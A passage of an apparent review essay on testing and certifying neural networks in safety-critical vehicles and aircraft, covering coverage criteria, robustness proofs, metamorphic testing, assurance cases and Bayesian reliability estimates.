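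Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also question the rankings that Yuan and colleagues used to judge criteria. In one ranking, Yuan and colleagues assumed that ordinary test images reveal faults better than images altered without changing the network's answer. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues checked this with 101 "mutant" networks containing deliberate mistakes of the kind developers make. The ordinary images exposed 44 mutants and the altered images exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumed ranking can be wrong. However, they accept the design of the experiment on guiding a search, so the evidence that NLC helps to find errors is stronger than the evidence that its score measures the quality of a test suite.

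### Criteria based on decision paths

Xie and colleagues instead count only the neurons that contribute most to a decision. They start from the score of the label that the network chose and work backwards, dividing it among the neurons of each layer. If $R_i$ is the share given to neuron $i$ and $f_y(x)$ is the score of the chosen label $y$, then in every layer

$$\sum_i R_i = f_y(x)$$

The neurons with the largest shares in each layer form a path. Xie and colleagues group similar paths from the training data, and a test raises coverage if it follows a different path or produces different values along a similar one. Blocking the outputs along a path changed the network's answer in 98.9% of cases on average, so the paths do matter to its decisions.

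Their path criteria distinguished test sets of equal size that contained different numbers of natural errors, which Li and colleagues had found older criteria failed to do. This is the most direct evidence that a coverage score can predict how many errors a suite reveals, but it comes from the researchers who designed the criteria, and suite size still affects some of their results. With 500 tests, the path criteria correlated strongly and positively with an even spread of answers in every network they tested, but with 100 tests some of the correlations were negative.

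Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, likewise focus on the important neurons in a layer and use them to assess how much the test inputs vary in meaning. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, this criterion had a lower average correlation with an even spread of answers than the path criteria did.

### Measuring the variety of inputs

Byun and colleagues leave the tested network out of the score altogether. They train a separate network to summarise each input in $d$ numbers, and divide the range of each number into $k$ sections that contain equal shares of the training data. Coverage is then

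$$\frac{\text{combinations of sections that contain at least one test}}{k^d}$$

With ten sections per number, two numbers give 100 combinations and six give a million. The score stays the same when developers retrain the tested network. The summarising network can also generate an example from a combination that no test covers, so a person can see what kind of input is missing. But if the summary leaves out a difference that matters for safety, no score based on it will reveal the gap.

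Byun and colleagues compared this measure with several structural criteria on nine networks. It produced suites that more closely resembled the expected mix of inputs and found nearly as many failures. Every criterion's effectiveness depended heavily on the data, the network and the settings, so a developer cannot assume that a criterion that worked on one system will work on another.

### Choosing which tests to label

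Test prioritisation addresses the labelling effort that the test oracle requires. Developers often have far more images than people can label, so they rank the unlabelled images by how likely each is to reveal a failure and label the highest-ranked first. They might rank images by the network's uncertainty about its answer, for example, or by surprise relative to the training data. Byun and colleagues found that adding prioritisation clearly improved the suites they built with coverage criteria.

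Suppose a network fails on 200 of 10,000 unlabelled images, and the developer can label only 500. A random choice would reveal about 10 failures. If a ranking placed half of the failures among the top 500, labelling those would reveal 100. The developer could not report 20% as the network's failure rate, because the ranking favours difficult images. Finding few failures among the top 500 would not prove that the network was safe either, since it could be confidently wrong on images ranked last. Estimating the failure rate still requires a separate random sample.

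### Where the evidence stands

In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues still list the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues add that researchers lack a comprehensive collection of real network faults for comparing criteria. They also find no conclusive evidence that formally stronger criteria detect more faults.

The evidence supports the claim that coverage-guided search finds failures, although the guidance often contributes less than the attack or image changes used with it. Neuron coverage does not reliably predict which test suite is better. Some newer criteria might, but they need independent tests on natural failures. The evidence does not support treating a high coverage score on passed tests as a sign that a network is safe.

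A low score can still be worth investigating. Usman and colleagues also measured the multisection coverage of the standard test sets, with ten sections per neuron. The image classifiers scored between 85% and 99%, but TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway, scored only 62%. They suggest that its simulated test images may not cover the full range of neuron values. An engineer could check whether those images leave out some lighting conditions or positions on the runway. This is harder than under DO-178C, where engineers trace a coverage gap to a requirement, a missing test or unnecessary code. A gap in neuron coverage identifies only a neuron and a range of values, so the engineer has to work out which real situations, if any, would produce those values.

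## What can be checked when the specification is missing?

When an engineer finds a situation the tests left out, someone still has to decide what the network should do. For a pedestrian detector, nobody can write the answer as a rule about pixel values, because pedestrians may be tall or short, half hidden by a parked car or carrying an umbrella, and each variation changes thousands of those values. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that rules can only partly define categories such as "pedestrian", and that examples have to supply the rest. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) adds that developers turn to machine learning because they cannot state clear requirements.

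ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that developers have completely specified each component's safety requirements, much as DO-178C does for aircraft software. But in practice, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the requirements are spread across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations.

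### Why better tools do not solve the problem

A verifier can only check a property that someone has specified. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a network detects a pedestrian in every image that contains one. The verifier needs constraints that describe exactly those images, but a program that could check whether an image meets them would already be a perfect pedestrian detector.

Testing and random sampling need less than a full specification. The oracle only has to judge the images in the test set, and a person can do that without being able to state a rule. The oracle still has to apply some standard. If two people disagree about whether a reflection in a shop window counts as a pedestrian, the measured failure rate depends on whose answer the tester uses. More samples or a higher coverage score will not settle the disagreement.

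### Tasks with a reference

Some networks replace an existing source of correct answers. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X looks up its advice in a precalculated table, which is hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that compress this table. The table serves as the specification. A developer can compare the network with every entry, or group neighbouring entries that give the same advice and have a verifier prove that the network gives that advice throughout each group.

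The compression is not exact, so some of the network's answers will differ from the table's. Werner and colleagues mention a hybrid design called Safety Net that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. Even a perfect match would show only that the network is as good as the table, because the network would repeat any bad advice the table gives.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) groups ACAS Xu with other aviation uses where machine learning is not strictly necessary but saves memory or computing time. Cofer thinks developers may be able to show that the network does nothing unintended in these uses. He considers perception the hardest to verify, because the networks are large and the requirements are hard to state.

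### A collision-avoidance network without a table

Engineers at Collins Aerospace studied a case between these extremes, a Boeing network that steers one aircraft away from another. Its eight inputs are distances, angles and a relative speed, so engineers can describe situations in physical terms, but there was no table to train it to reproduce. It learned by trial and error in a simulator that penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and rewarded it for returning to its route. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and its output is a turn of up to 3 degrees per second left or right. It had already been used in a controlled flight test with two real aircraft.

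The engineers wrote properties based on what they expected an aircraft to do, and checked them with Marabou, a verifier that succeeded Reluplex. Six of the properties describe particular encounters:

- If the aircraft are about to meet head-on, the network should turn.
- If another aircraft is catching up from behind, it should turn.
- If another aircraft is close alongside and flying the same way, it should not turn towards it.
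- If another aircraft is close alongside and flying the opposite way, it should not turn towards it.
- If another aircraft is approaching from the right and dangerously close, it should turn left.
- If the other aircraft is far away, it should stay on course without strong turns.

The network met only one of the six expectations. Cofer reports that it always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away.

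Another property concerned the minimum distance. No algorithm can decide in general whether a network-controlled aircraft with realistic dynamics will ever reach an unsafe position. The engineers therefore looked only at the moment when the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart, and asked whether the network's next turn would bring them closer. If both fly at speed $v$, the distance $D$ changes at the rate

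$$\dot D = v\,\big(\cos(\beta - \psi) - \cos(\beta - \omega)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the direction of the other aircraft, $\psi$ is its heading relative to the network's aircraft, and $\omega$ is the angle that the network turns in the next second, with right turns positive. For an aircraft on the right, the distance shrinks whenever $\omega > \psi$. If that aircraft's heading is 1 degree further to the left, for example, the network has to turn left by at least 1 degree. This condition is linear, so Marabou can check it.

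The engineers considered only relative headings between −3 and 3 degrees, where the network's choice makes a difference. They sampled directions from 0 to 180 degrees for the other aircraft and found violations in every sampled direction. Cofer describes this as unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft does not turn away from an incoming one at the minimum distance. The engineers also checked local robustness around five inputs. At one of them, a change of 0.02 on the network's normalised scale was enough to change a strong left turn to a right turn. They concluded that the network had little training in these critical situations because the simulator had rarely produced them.

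Cofer's slides list "Coverage of input space?" as an open question. The properties cover six kinds of encounter and one boundary. Even in these cases, Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so the engineers had to fix some angles at chosen values and left the values between them unchecked. Outside them, nobody has stated what the network should do. The study found real faults that a flight test had not ruled out, but the engineers had no way to tell when their list of properties was long enough.

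### Local robustness and the size of the region

For images, the most common substitute for a specification is local robustness, which means that a network's label stays the same for all images within a chosen distance of a given image. Checking this doesn't require a definition of, say, a pedestrian. But a network that gives every image the same label is locally robust around any image and at any distance, so a developer has to report accuracy as well.

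Proofs of robustness usually cover only tiny changes, but a radius can also be too large, so that the region includes images whose correct label is different. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image with brightness 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image, measured by the largest change to any pixel. A network that is robust at that radius around every image must therefore give every image the same label.

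Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the problem starts earlier. They write the smallest change that alters the correct label of an image $x$ as

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \text{people give } x + \Delta \text{ a different valid label}\}$$

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different correct label. If a network gives the same label to every input within a distance greater than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it must be wrong somewhere in that region. Researchers tested a digit classifier that was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.4. They edited images by hand within that limit to look like other digits. People changed their answer for 88% of the edited images, and the network agreed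 with people on only 12%. For many of these images, the valid proof guaranteed the wrong label.

Some of the proofs described earlier allow each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, a radius of about 0.03. A change that small is unlikely to turn one object into another in an ordinary photograph, but the radius is also too small to cover the changes caused by rain or a moving camera.

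A better measure of distance could help in principle, but it would have to place every image closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program that had the measure and one labelled example of each kind could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Choosing the right distance therefore brings back the problem that local robustness was supposed to avoid.

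### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018) defines it as

$$p(f_I(x)) = f_O(p(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where $p$ is the correct program, $f_I$ changes the input and $f_O$ gives the corresponding change in the output. A tester who does not know the sine of 0.7 can still check that $\sin(-0.7) = -\sin(0.7)$ and that $\sin(0.7 + 2\pi) = \sin(0.7)$. However, a program that always returns zero passes both checks.

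For driving networks, a typical relation is that rain should not change the steering. *DeepTest* uses such relations because a full specification would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. Requiring exactly the same angle would cause many false alarms, since several angles may be safe. The paper therefore allows some error:

$$(\hat\theta - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}$$

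Here $\hat\theta$ is the human driver's angle in the original scene, $\theta_t$ is the network's angle in the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original scenes. The tester chooses $\lambda$, which strongly affects how many faults the three tested networks appear to have:

| λ | Violations in fog | Violations in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 3 | 5,452 | 1,483 |
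| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

With $\lambda = 5$ and other kinds of change included, the researchers found 6,339 violations and judged 130 of them to be false alarms. Most were therefore probably real errors, but the table gives no natural threshold for passing. The rule is also more lenient towards less accurate networks, because a larger error on the original scenes raises the limit.

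The relation must also apply to the right output. Rain may be a good reason to slow down even if it doesn't change the correct steering angle. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a relation that a car should slow down when day changes to night, and others that steering should stay the same when, for example, more vehicles or pedestrians appear.

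*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to derive relations from German and Californian traffic rules, and image generators to alter real driving scenes accordingly. Three experts agreed that over 93% of the relations matched the rules, but some relations hold only in certain circumstances. For example, adding a 50 km/h sign should slow the car only if it is going faster than that, and a stopped car should not keep the same speed at a green light. Liang and colleagues try to filter out unsuitable scenes, but fewer than half of the altered scenes passed their validity checks, mostly because the image tools failed to make the requested change.

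Fifteen licensed drivers then judged whether the network's response was reasonable in 118 of the valid cases. Their judgement matched the relation's result in 66.2% of cases. The relations missed about 39% of the responses that drivers considered unreasonable, and about a third of the violations they detected seemed acceptable to the drivers. In one case, the network kept its speed when snow appeared, which violated the relation even though the drivers considered it safe. The drivers also often disagreed with each other, so human judgement was not a firm standard either.

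### Requirements based on human performance

Hu and colleagues measure what people can see and require a network to do as well under the same conditions. They express the visible damage to an image as

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of how much visual information survives a change. If the change is invisible or improves the image, they set $\Delta_v$ to zero. About 2,000 people saw original and altered images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. For each of eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, Hu and colleagues found the level of damage at which people's performance dropped significantly. For frost it was 0.84.

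They turned each threshold into a requirement that a machine can check. For damage up to the threshold, the network's accuracy must be no lower than on the original images:

$$\text{accuracy}(\Delta_v \le t) \ge \text{accuracy}(\text{originals})$$

A similar requirement, with its own threshold, applies to how often the network's answer stays the same after a permitted change, and checking it needs no labels. The permitted changes are much larger than those in most robustness proofs, and an authority can examine the justification for them.

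None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failures were large, with one network's accuracy on small images falling from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated. Other failures had more to do with the strictness of the test. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, scored 99.53% on original images and 99.08% on noisy ones, a drop smaller than the estimate's standard error of 0.61 percentage points. To pass with that standard error, its accuracy would have had to rise by a full percentage point with noise, to more than 100%.

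The requirements also share a weakness with local robustness. A network that labels every image "car" meets the requirement that its answers stay the same. The thresholds also apply only to images like those in the experiment. For frost, the accuracy threshold was 0.61 for the smaller, blurrier images and 0.84 for the larger ones. A developer would need to repeat the experiment for each new task or type of camera.

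*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change and 16 categories of object. No network matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency, though a few did slightly better than people at particular levels of damage. The damage measure works for pixel changes, such as noise and blur, but not for geometric changes, so a requirement built on it would not cover a new camera angle.

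### Labelled examples and patterns of neurons

Another option is to treat labelled data as the specification. People can label images without defining "pedestrian", but many networks can agree with every label and still behave differently on new images. If none of the images shows a person in a wheelchair, the data do not specify whether the network should detect one. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* concludes that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification.

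Developers can write requirements for the data, such as how many images they need of each kind, but these requirements are only weakly linked to the network's behaviour. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described people setting requirements for sensors, data and label precision, which "somehow should influence the model accuracy".

Properties can also come from the trained network itself. Cofer lists a method that looks for patterns of active and inactive neurons that guarantee a desirable output. The two-input network from earlier has such a pattern if its output is again the middle sum of the second hidden layer. Whenever the third neuron of the first layer is inactive, the output is $3(4x_1 + x_2)$, which is never negative. A tool could find this pattern by running examples, and a verifier could prove that it always gives a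 non-negative output.

Such a property describes what the network does, and a person still has to judge whether that is right. Suppose a detector has learned to treat small figures as background. A tool might extract the property that a certain pattern of neuron activations always leads to the output "no pedestrian", and a verifier could prove it, even though the pattern appears whenever a child crosses the road.

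### Describing the operating conditions

Developers who can't specify the right output may still be able to specify the inputs. Werner and colleagues propose a table for the operational design domain that lists each operating parameter with its range and distribution. For the Boeing network, it might include speeds of 50 to 70 metres per second, the range in the training simulator. Developers can use the table to check whether their data are complete and representative, and to decide what the system should do with inputs outside these ranges.

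The table does not give the correct answer under the listed conditions. Werner and colleagues address seven of EASA's objectives with their method and acknowledge that it cannot support a complete assurance case by itself.

A description of the operating conditions can also leave out something important. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes simulated tests of a pedestrian detector that at first gave inconsistent results for both adults and children. The researchers then varied one condition at a time. Detection of children remained unreliable even when weather, walking speed, location and clothing were fixed. In fog, the detector consistently missed children but was only occasionally late in detecting adults. With only five foggy runs for each group, all in simulation, the results do not give a precise failure rate, but they show that a requirement to detect "pedestrians" needs to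 mention size. If size is not a listed condition, a developer could cover every listed combination using only adults.

### Is a system without a specification uncertifiable?

One argument for answering yes is that certification requires an authority to find that a product meets its requirements, which it cannot do if nobody can state them completely. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C depends on a traceable link from requirements to code, which a trained network lacks. It also objects that the output of such systems is not deterministic, but this does not apply to a network with fixed weights on hardware that calculates in a fixed order. The lack of a traceable link is the more serious objection, because it leaves a reviewer unable to tell which behaviours are intended.

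An authority can check a limited claim without a complete specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommends partial specifications where they are possible. For example, if no pedestrian is more than 9 feet tall, the system can reject any pedestrian detection taller than that. This removes some false alarms, but a detector that never reports a pedestrian would also satisfy the rule.

Measured performance can partly make up for a missing specification. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives the performance a sign-detection network needs from a safety objective for the whole system. The resulting range for the probability of a miss is about 9% to 18%, which is lenient because the system bases its decision on repeated detections. For example, suppose a system fails only if its network misses a sign six times in a row. If the network misses 10% of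 the time and the misses are independent, the system fails once in a million cases.

But the misses may not be independent. A detector that misses a child in one foggy image will probably miss the same child in the next, so six misses in a row could be almost as likely as one. An average miss rate can hide this if most test images show adults in clear weather.

A missing specification is therefore a convincing objection to the claim that a perception network has no unintended behaviour, because nobody has fully stated what behaviour is intended. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a network misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in daylight. Testing the network on about 3,000 randomly chosen, correctly labelled pedestrians, with no misses, would support that claim at 95% confidence. Making the same claim for children would take another 3,000 examples, all of children. The developer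 can collect these only after someone has recognised that children need a separate test.

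## How can partial evidence support a safety claim?

A test can show that a network misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in daylight, but an authority has to decide whether the whole vehicle is safe. Developers use an assurance case to argue from the test result to the safety of the vehicle. British nuclear regulation already requires such arguments, as Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*.

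### A small assurance case

Suppose a driverless shuttle runs in daylight on a fixed route. A network detects pedestrians in camera images, and a separate monitor uses a laser scanner to look for anyone the network missed. The top claim is that the shuttle fails to stop for at most 1 in 100,000 pedestrians who step into its path. The developer's argument splits this into smaller claims:

- The network misses at most 1 in 1,000 of these pedestrians.
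- The monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of the pedestrians that the network misses.
- The shuttle always stops in time if either of them detects the pedestrian.

The developer also has to explain why these claims together are enough. Here they are enough because the shuttle can fail to stop only if both detectors miss the pedestrian or the braking fails. Dong, Huang and colleagues recommend using a hazard analysis to find the ways an accident could happen, then a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine) to work out how often each component can be allowed to fail.

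Each claim needs evidence, and each piece of evidence is open to doubts that could defeat it:

| Evidence about the network | What it supports | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness proofs around test images | Slight camera noise will not hide a pedestrian whom the network detected in those images | The shuttle's camera may be noisier than the proofs allow |
| Coverage report | The tests include every listed combination of lighting, clothing and position | The list may leave out wheelchair users |
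| No misses on 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrians | The network misses at most 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence | The pedestrians may come from a different route |

Only the failure-rate estimate bears directly on the number in the claim. The proofs and the coverage report help answer doubts about that estimate. The three results can't be added together, because one is a share of images, one is a share of a list and one is a probability. They may also share a weakness. If all three rely on images without wheelchair users, all three can look good even if the network misses every wheelchair user.

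### Adding up the cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, propose a way to combine robustness evidence with the operational profile. They divide the possible inputs into $m$ small cells, each with one correct label. If $Op_i$ is the probability that an input in use falls into cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the chance that the network mislabels a random input from that cell, the overall probability of a wrong answer is

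$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

A network might receive only the distance to the car ahead and output "brake" or "continue". The correct output is "brake" below 30 metres.

| Cell | Correct answer | Probability in use | Chance of a wrong answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | Brake | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| 30–60 m | Continue | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| 60–90 m | Continue | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
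| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.00077 |

The network gives a wrong answer 0.077% of the time. Most of these errors occur in the rarest cell, so a proof that the network is always right beyond 60 metres would lower the total error rate only to 0.068%. If heavier traffic raised the share of short distances from 1% to 10%, and the share of the longest ones fell by the same amount, the total would rise to 0.53%. An authority would also want a separate total for each of the two kinds of error, because failing to brake is usually more dangerous than braking needlessly.

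The entries in the table are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the total. If $V$ stands for variance and the estimates are independent,

$$V[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\lambda_i^2\,V[Op_i] + Op_i^2\,V[\lambda_i] + V[Op_i]\,V[\lambda_i]\right)$$

Suppose the tester estimated the chances of a wrong answer from 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 random inputs in the three cells, and knows the profile exactly. The upper limit on the total chance of a wrong answer, at 97.5% confidence, is then about 0.094%. If the 1% share of short distances is instead an estimate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, the limit rises to 0.103%. A developer who had to show a rate below 0.1% would pass in the first case and fail in the second, with the same network and test results.

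### Where the cell model can go wrong

The model needs data that reflect the operational profile, but developers often collect training data with equal numbers of each label. It also needs cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label. A cell from 20 to 40 metres would be too large, and the model would count every input in it as a failure, but only if the labelled data included both correct labels.

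Dong, Huang and colleagues choose the cell size by measuring how far apart examples with different labels are. For handwritten digits, they treat images of different digits as at least 0.74 apart, where distance is the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. But the hand-edited digits in the study by Tramèr and colleagues were within 0.4 of the originals, and people usually read them as different digits. Even if such images are rare in use, they show that a gap between differently labelled images in a collection need not hold for all possible images.

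Most cells contain no labelled data at all. In these, the model takes random inputs and treats the network's most common answer as correct. A network that is wrong throughout an empty cell therefore gets a perfect score there. Results from Dong, Huang and colleagues on three sets of points in a square suggest that this matters:

| Data | Error rate on test points | Cell model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
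| Sparse | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| From a challenge set by Siemens | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points follow the operational profile, both columns estimate the same probability. The cell model's estimate is lower in every row, and the difference is largest for the sparse data, where I expect the largest number of empty cells to matter.

 Dong, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that letting the network decide is a strong assumption, and suggest paying people to label some of these cells.

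The problem is much harder for images, because dividing each of the 3,072 colour values in a small photograph into ten sections would give $10^{3072}$ cells. Dong, Huang and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate from these how common each kind of image is, and check only a sample of cells around images they already have. Checking 1,000 cells takes just under two hours for small photographs, at 6.74 seconds per cell. The result does not cover images unlike any they already have.

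### Starting from partial confidence

Before testing begins, an authority may already have reasons to trust a system, such as design reviews, proofs and simulations. Bayesian statistics can combine this earlier confidence with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference can work with much less, such as a statement that the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most some goal $\varepsilon$. It uses whichever set of probabilities fits this statement and gives the least support to the safety claim.

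Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. If the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and the cars then cover $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is at least

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\theta}{(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\theta + (1-p)^n\,(1-\theta)}$$

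In this worst case, a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than $p$, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. Suppose the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim is that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The formula gives these distances for 95% confidence in the claim:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles needed without a death |
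|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which assumes no prior confidence, required 275 million miles of driving. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence that the system meets the goal needs no driving, because the earlier evidence already provides the required confidence. However, no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal.

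Changing the system weakens the evidence. Suppose a car has covered the 69 million miles and the developer then updates it. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed, because the assessor no longer has direct grounds for 90% confidence in the goal.

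Robustness proofs can supply the confidence needed before testing, as *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) explains. If proofs cover 99.99% of the inputs that a simple network receives in use, it fails on at most 1 input in 10,000, provided that the verifier is right and every input in a proven region has the same correct label. If an assessor is 90% confident of both conditions, about 830 tests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the network fails on at most 1 input in 1,000. Without the proofs, it would take about 3,000. For a camera network, the proven regions contain almost none of the images it will receive, so the same method gives an upper limit on the failure rate close to 1, which is useless.

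The worst case also depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the cautious starting assumptions for bounding the failure rate differ from those for predicting that the next thousand uses will go well. An assessor who reuses assumptions from one calculation in another can end up overconfident. Salako and Muhammad also cite earlier results in which even slight dependence between successive test outcomes changed the conclusions significantly.

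### Monitors, fallbacks and people

The design of the whole system can reduce what a developer has to show about the network. Without its monitor, the shuttle's network would have to miss at most 1 in 100,000 pedestrians, and showing this would take about 300,000 tests without a miss. If the monitor misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100, independently of the network, the network can miss up to 1 in 1,000. About 3,000 tests of the network and 300 of the monitor, all without a miss, would then support the two limits, each at 95% confidence.

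But the network and the monitor may miss the same people. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is hard to detect, perhaps because a parked van hides most of their body, and each detector misses half of these. Suppose also that the overall miss rates are still 1 in 1,000 for the network and 1 in 100 for the monitor, and that the detectors are independent for everyone else. The probability that both miss a pedestrian is

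$$0.001 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.999 \times 0.0005 \times 0.0095 \;\approx\; 0.00025$$

The shuttle now fails to stop for about 1 pedestrian in 3,900 instead of 1 in 100,000, so the monitor makes it about 4 times safer rather than 100 times.

Separate tests of the two detectors would not reveal this, since neither miss rate has changed. The developer has to test the monitor on pedestrians whom the network misses. Finding 300 of them by random sampling would take about 300,000 pedestrians, as many as testing the network alone to the stricter target. Adding the monitor therefore reduces testing only if the developer has a good reason to expect the two detectors to miss different pedestrians. For example, a laser scanner could detect a pedestrian whom the network misses because of the colour of their coat, but both would miss a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

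Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a common design in which one channel drives, another checks its decisions, and a fallback takes over if the checker rejects them. The fallback can be much simpler than the driving network. Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe a version in which a small backup classifier, which engineers can formally verify, decides whenever the main classifier has low confidence. The backup does not help when the main classifier is wrong but has high confidence.

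A monitor that stops the vehicle constantly would never miss a danger, so developers have to count its false alarms as well as its misses. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. If the log recorded only the total of four failures, an assessor could not tell whether the number of misses was zero, four or something in between. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Labelling the failures is also difficult, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in simulation.

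A person can act as the check too. Collins's cruise-altitude function needed only level D assurance partly because the pilot made the decision. If a pilot independently caught 90% of a network's errors, the rate of uncorrected errors would fall to a tenth of the network's error rate. But a pilot who sees the runway through the same fog as the camera may make the same mistake, and may have only seconds to notice it.

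### A list of evidence and a set of premises

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, lists the evidence that developers should collect for aircraft. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the evidence has to establish. Most of its writers work for GE companies, and the FAA published the report without adopting it as policy.

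Paul and colleagues' hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a separate unit, in which a filter rejects unusual images and a network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The flight management system compares the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. They assign the system to level A because its failure could be catastrophic whether or not a person can override it.

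The argument has to establish three "Overarching Properties":

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the system.
- Correctness: the system behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show for a network, because engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead require developers to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard and write a requirement to address each one. For example, if the network gives a wrong answer for an ordinary image, its own unit cannot detect the error. The requirement therefore applies to the flight management system, which must announce a failure if all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

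That requirement does not help if the units agree on a wrong answer. Paul and colleagues list misleading output from the combined units as a catastrophic failure, but do not estimate how likely it is. Their example network gives some reason for concern. Its squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions, so three copies could all be inaccurate on the same night landing. The training images also came from a simulated camera on the right wing and covered a single runway, while the proposed system has cameras on the nose and left wing too.

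The kinds of evidence in NASA's list fit into this argument as follows:

| Evidence in NASA's list | Property it mainly supports | What remains open in the runway case |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, safety constraints and operating conditions | Intent | Whether the conditions are complete |
| Model design, complexity and choice of algorithm | Correctness | How these choices affect the failure rate |
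| Performance during training, after training and after conversion to a working program | Correctness | Performance on real runways |
| Details of the conversion | Correctness | Whether image processing on the aircraft matches that used in training |
| Integration into the wider system | Innocuity | How often the three units fail together |
| Verification and validation of all of these | All three | How much is enough |

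Agogino and colleagues say they do not address how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of criticality. Paul and colleagues do not prescribe how to show that a premise holds, and they list the failure probability of a network as an open question. A developer could therefore follow both reports and still not know whether the evidence was strong enough for level A.

### Unsupported judgement

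A sceptic can object that these arguments only make guesses look rigorous. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about confidence formed before testing also apply to the 90% confidence assumed in the conservative Bayesian calculation, where every other assumption is conservative. Zhao, Banks and colleagues agree that nobody has a rigorous way to choose that number, but reply that every safety case depends on someone's confidence in its claims. That is true, but it doesn't help an authority decide whether 90% is reasonable.

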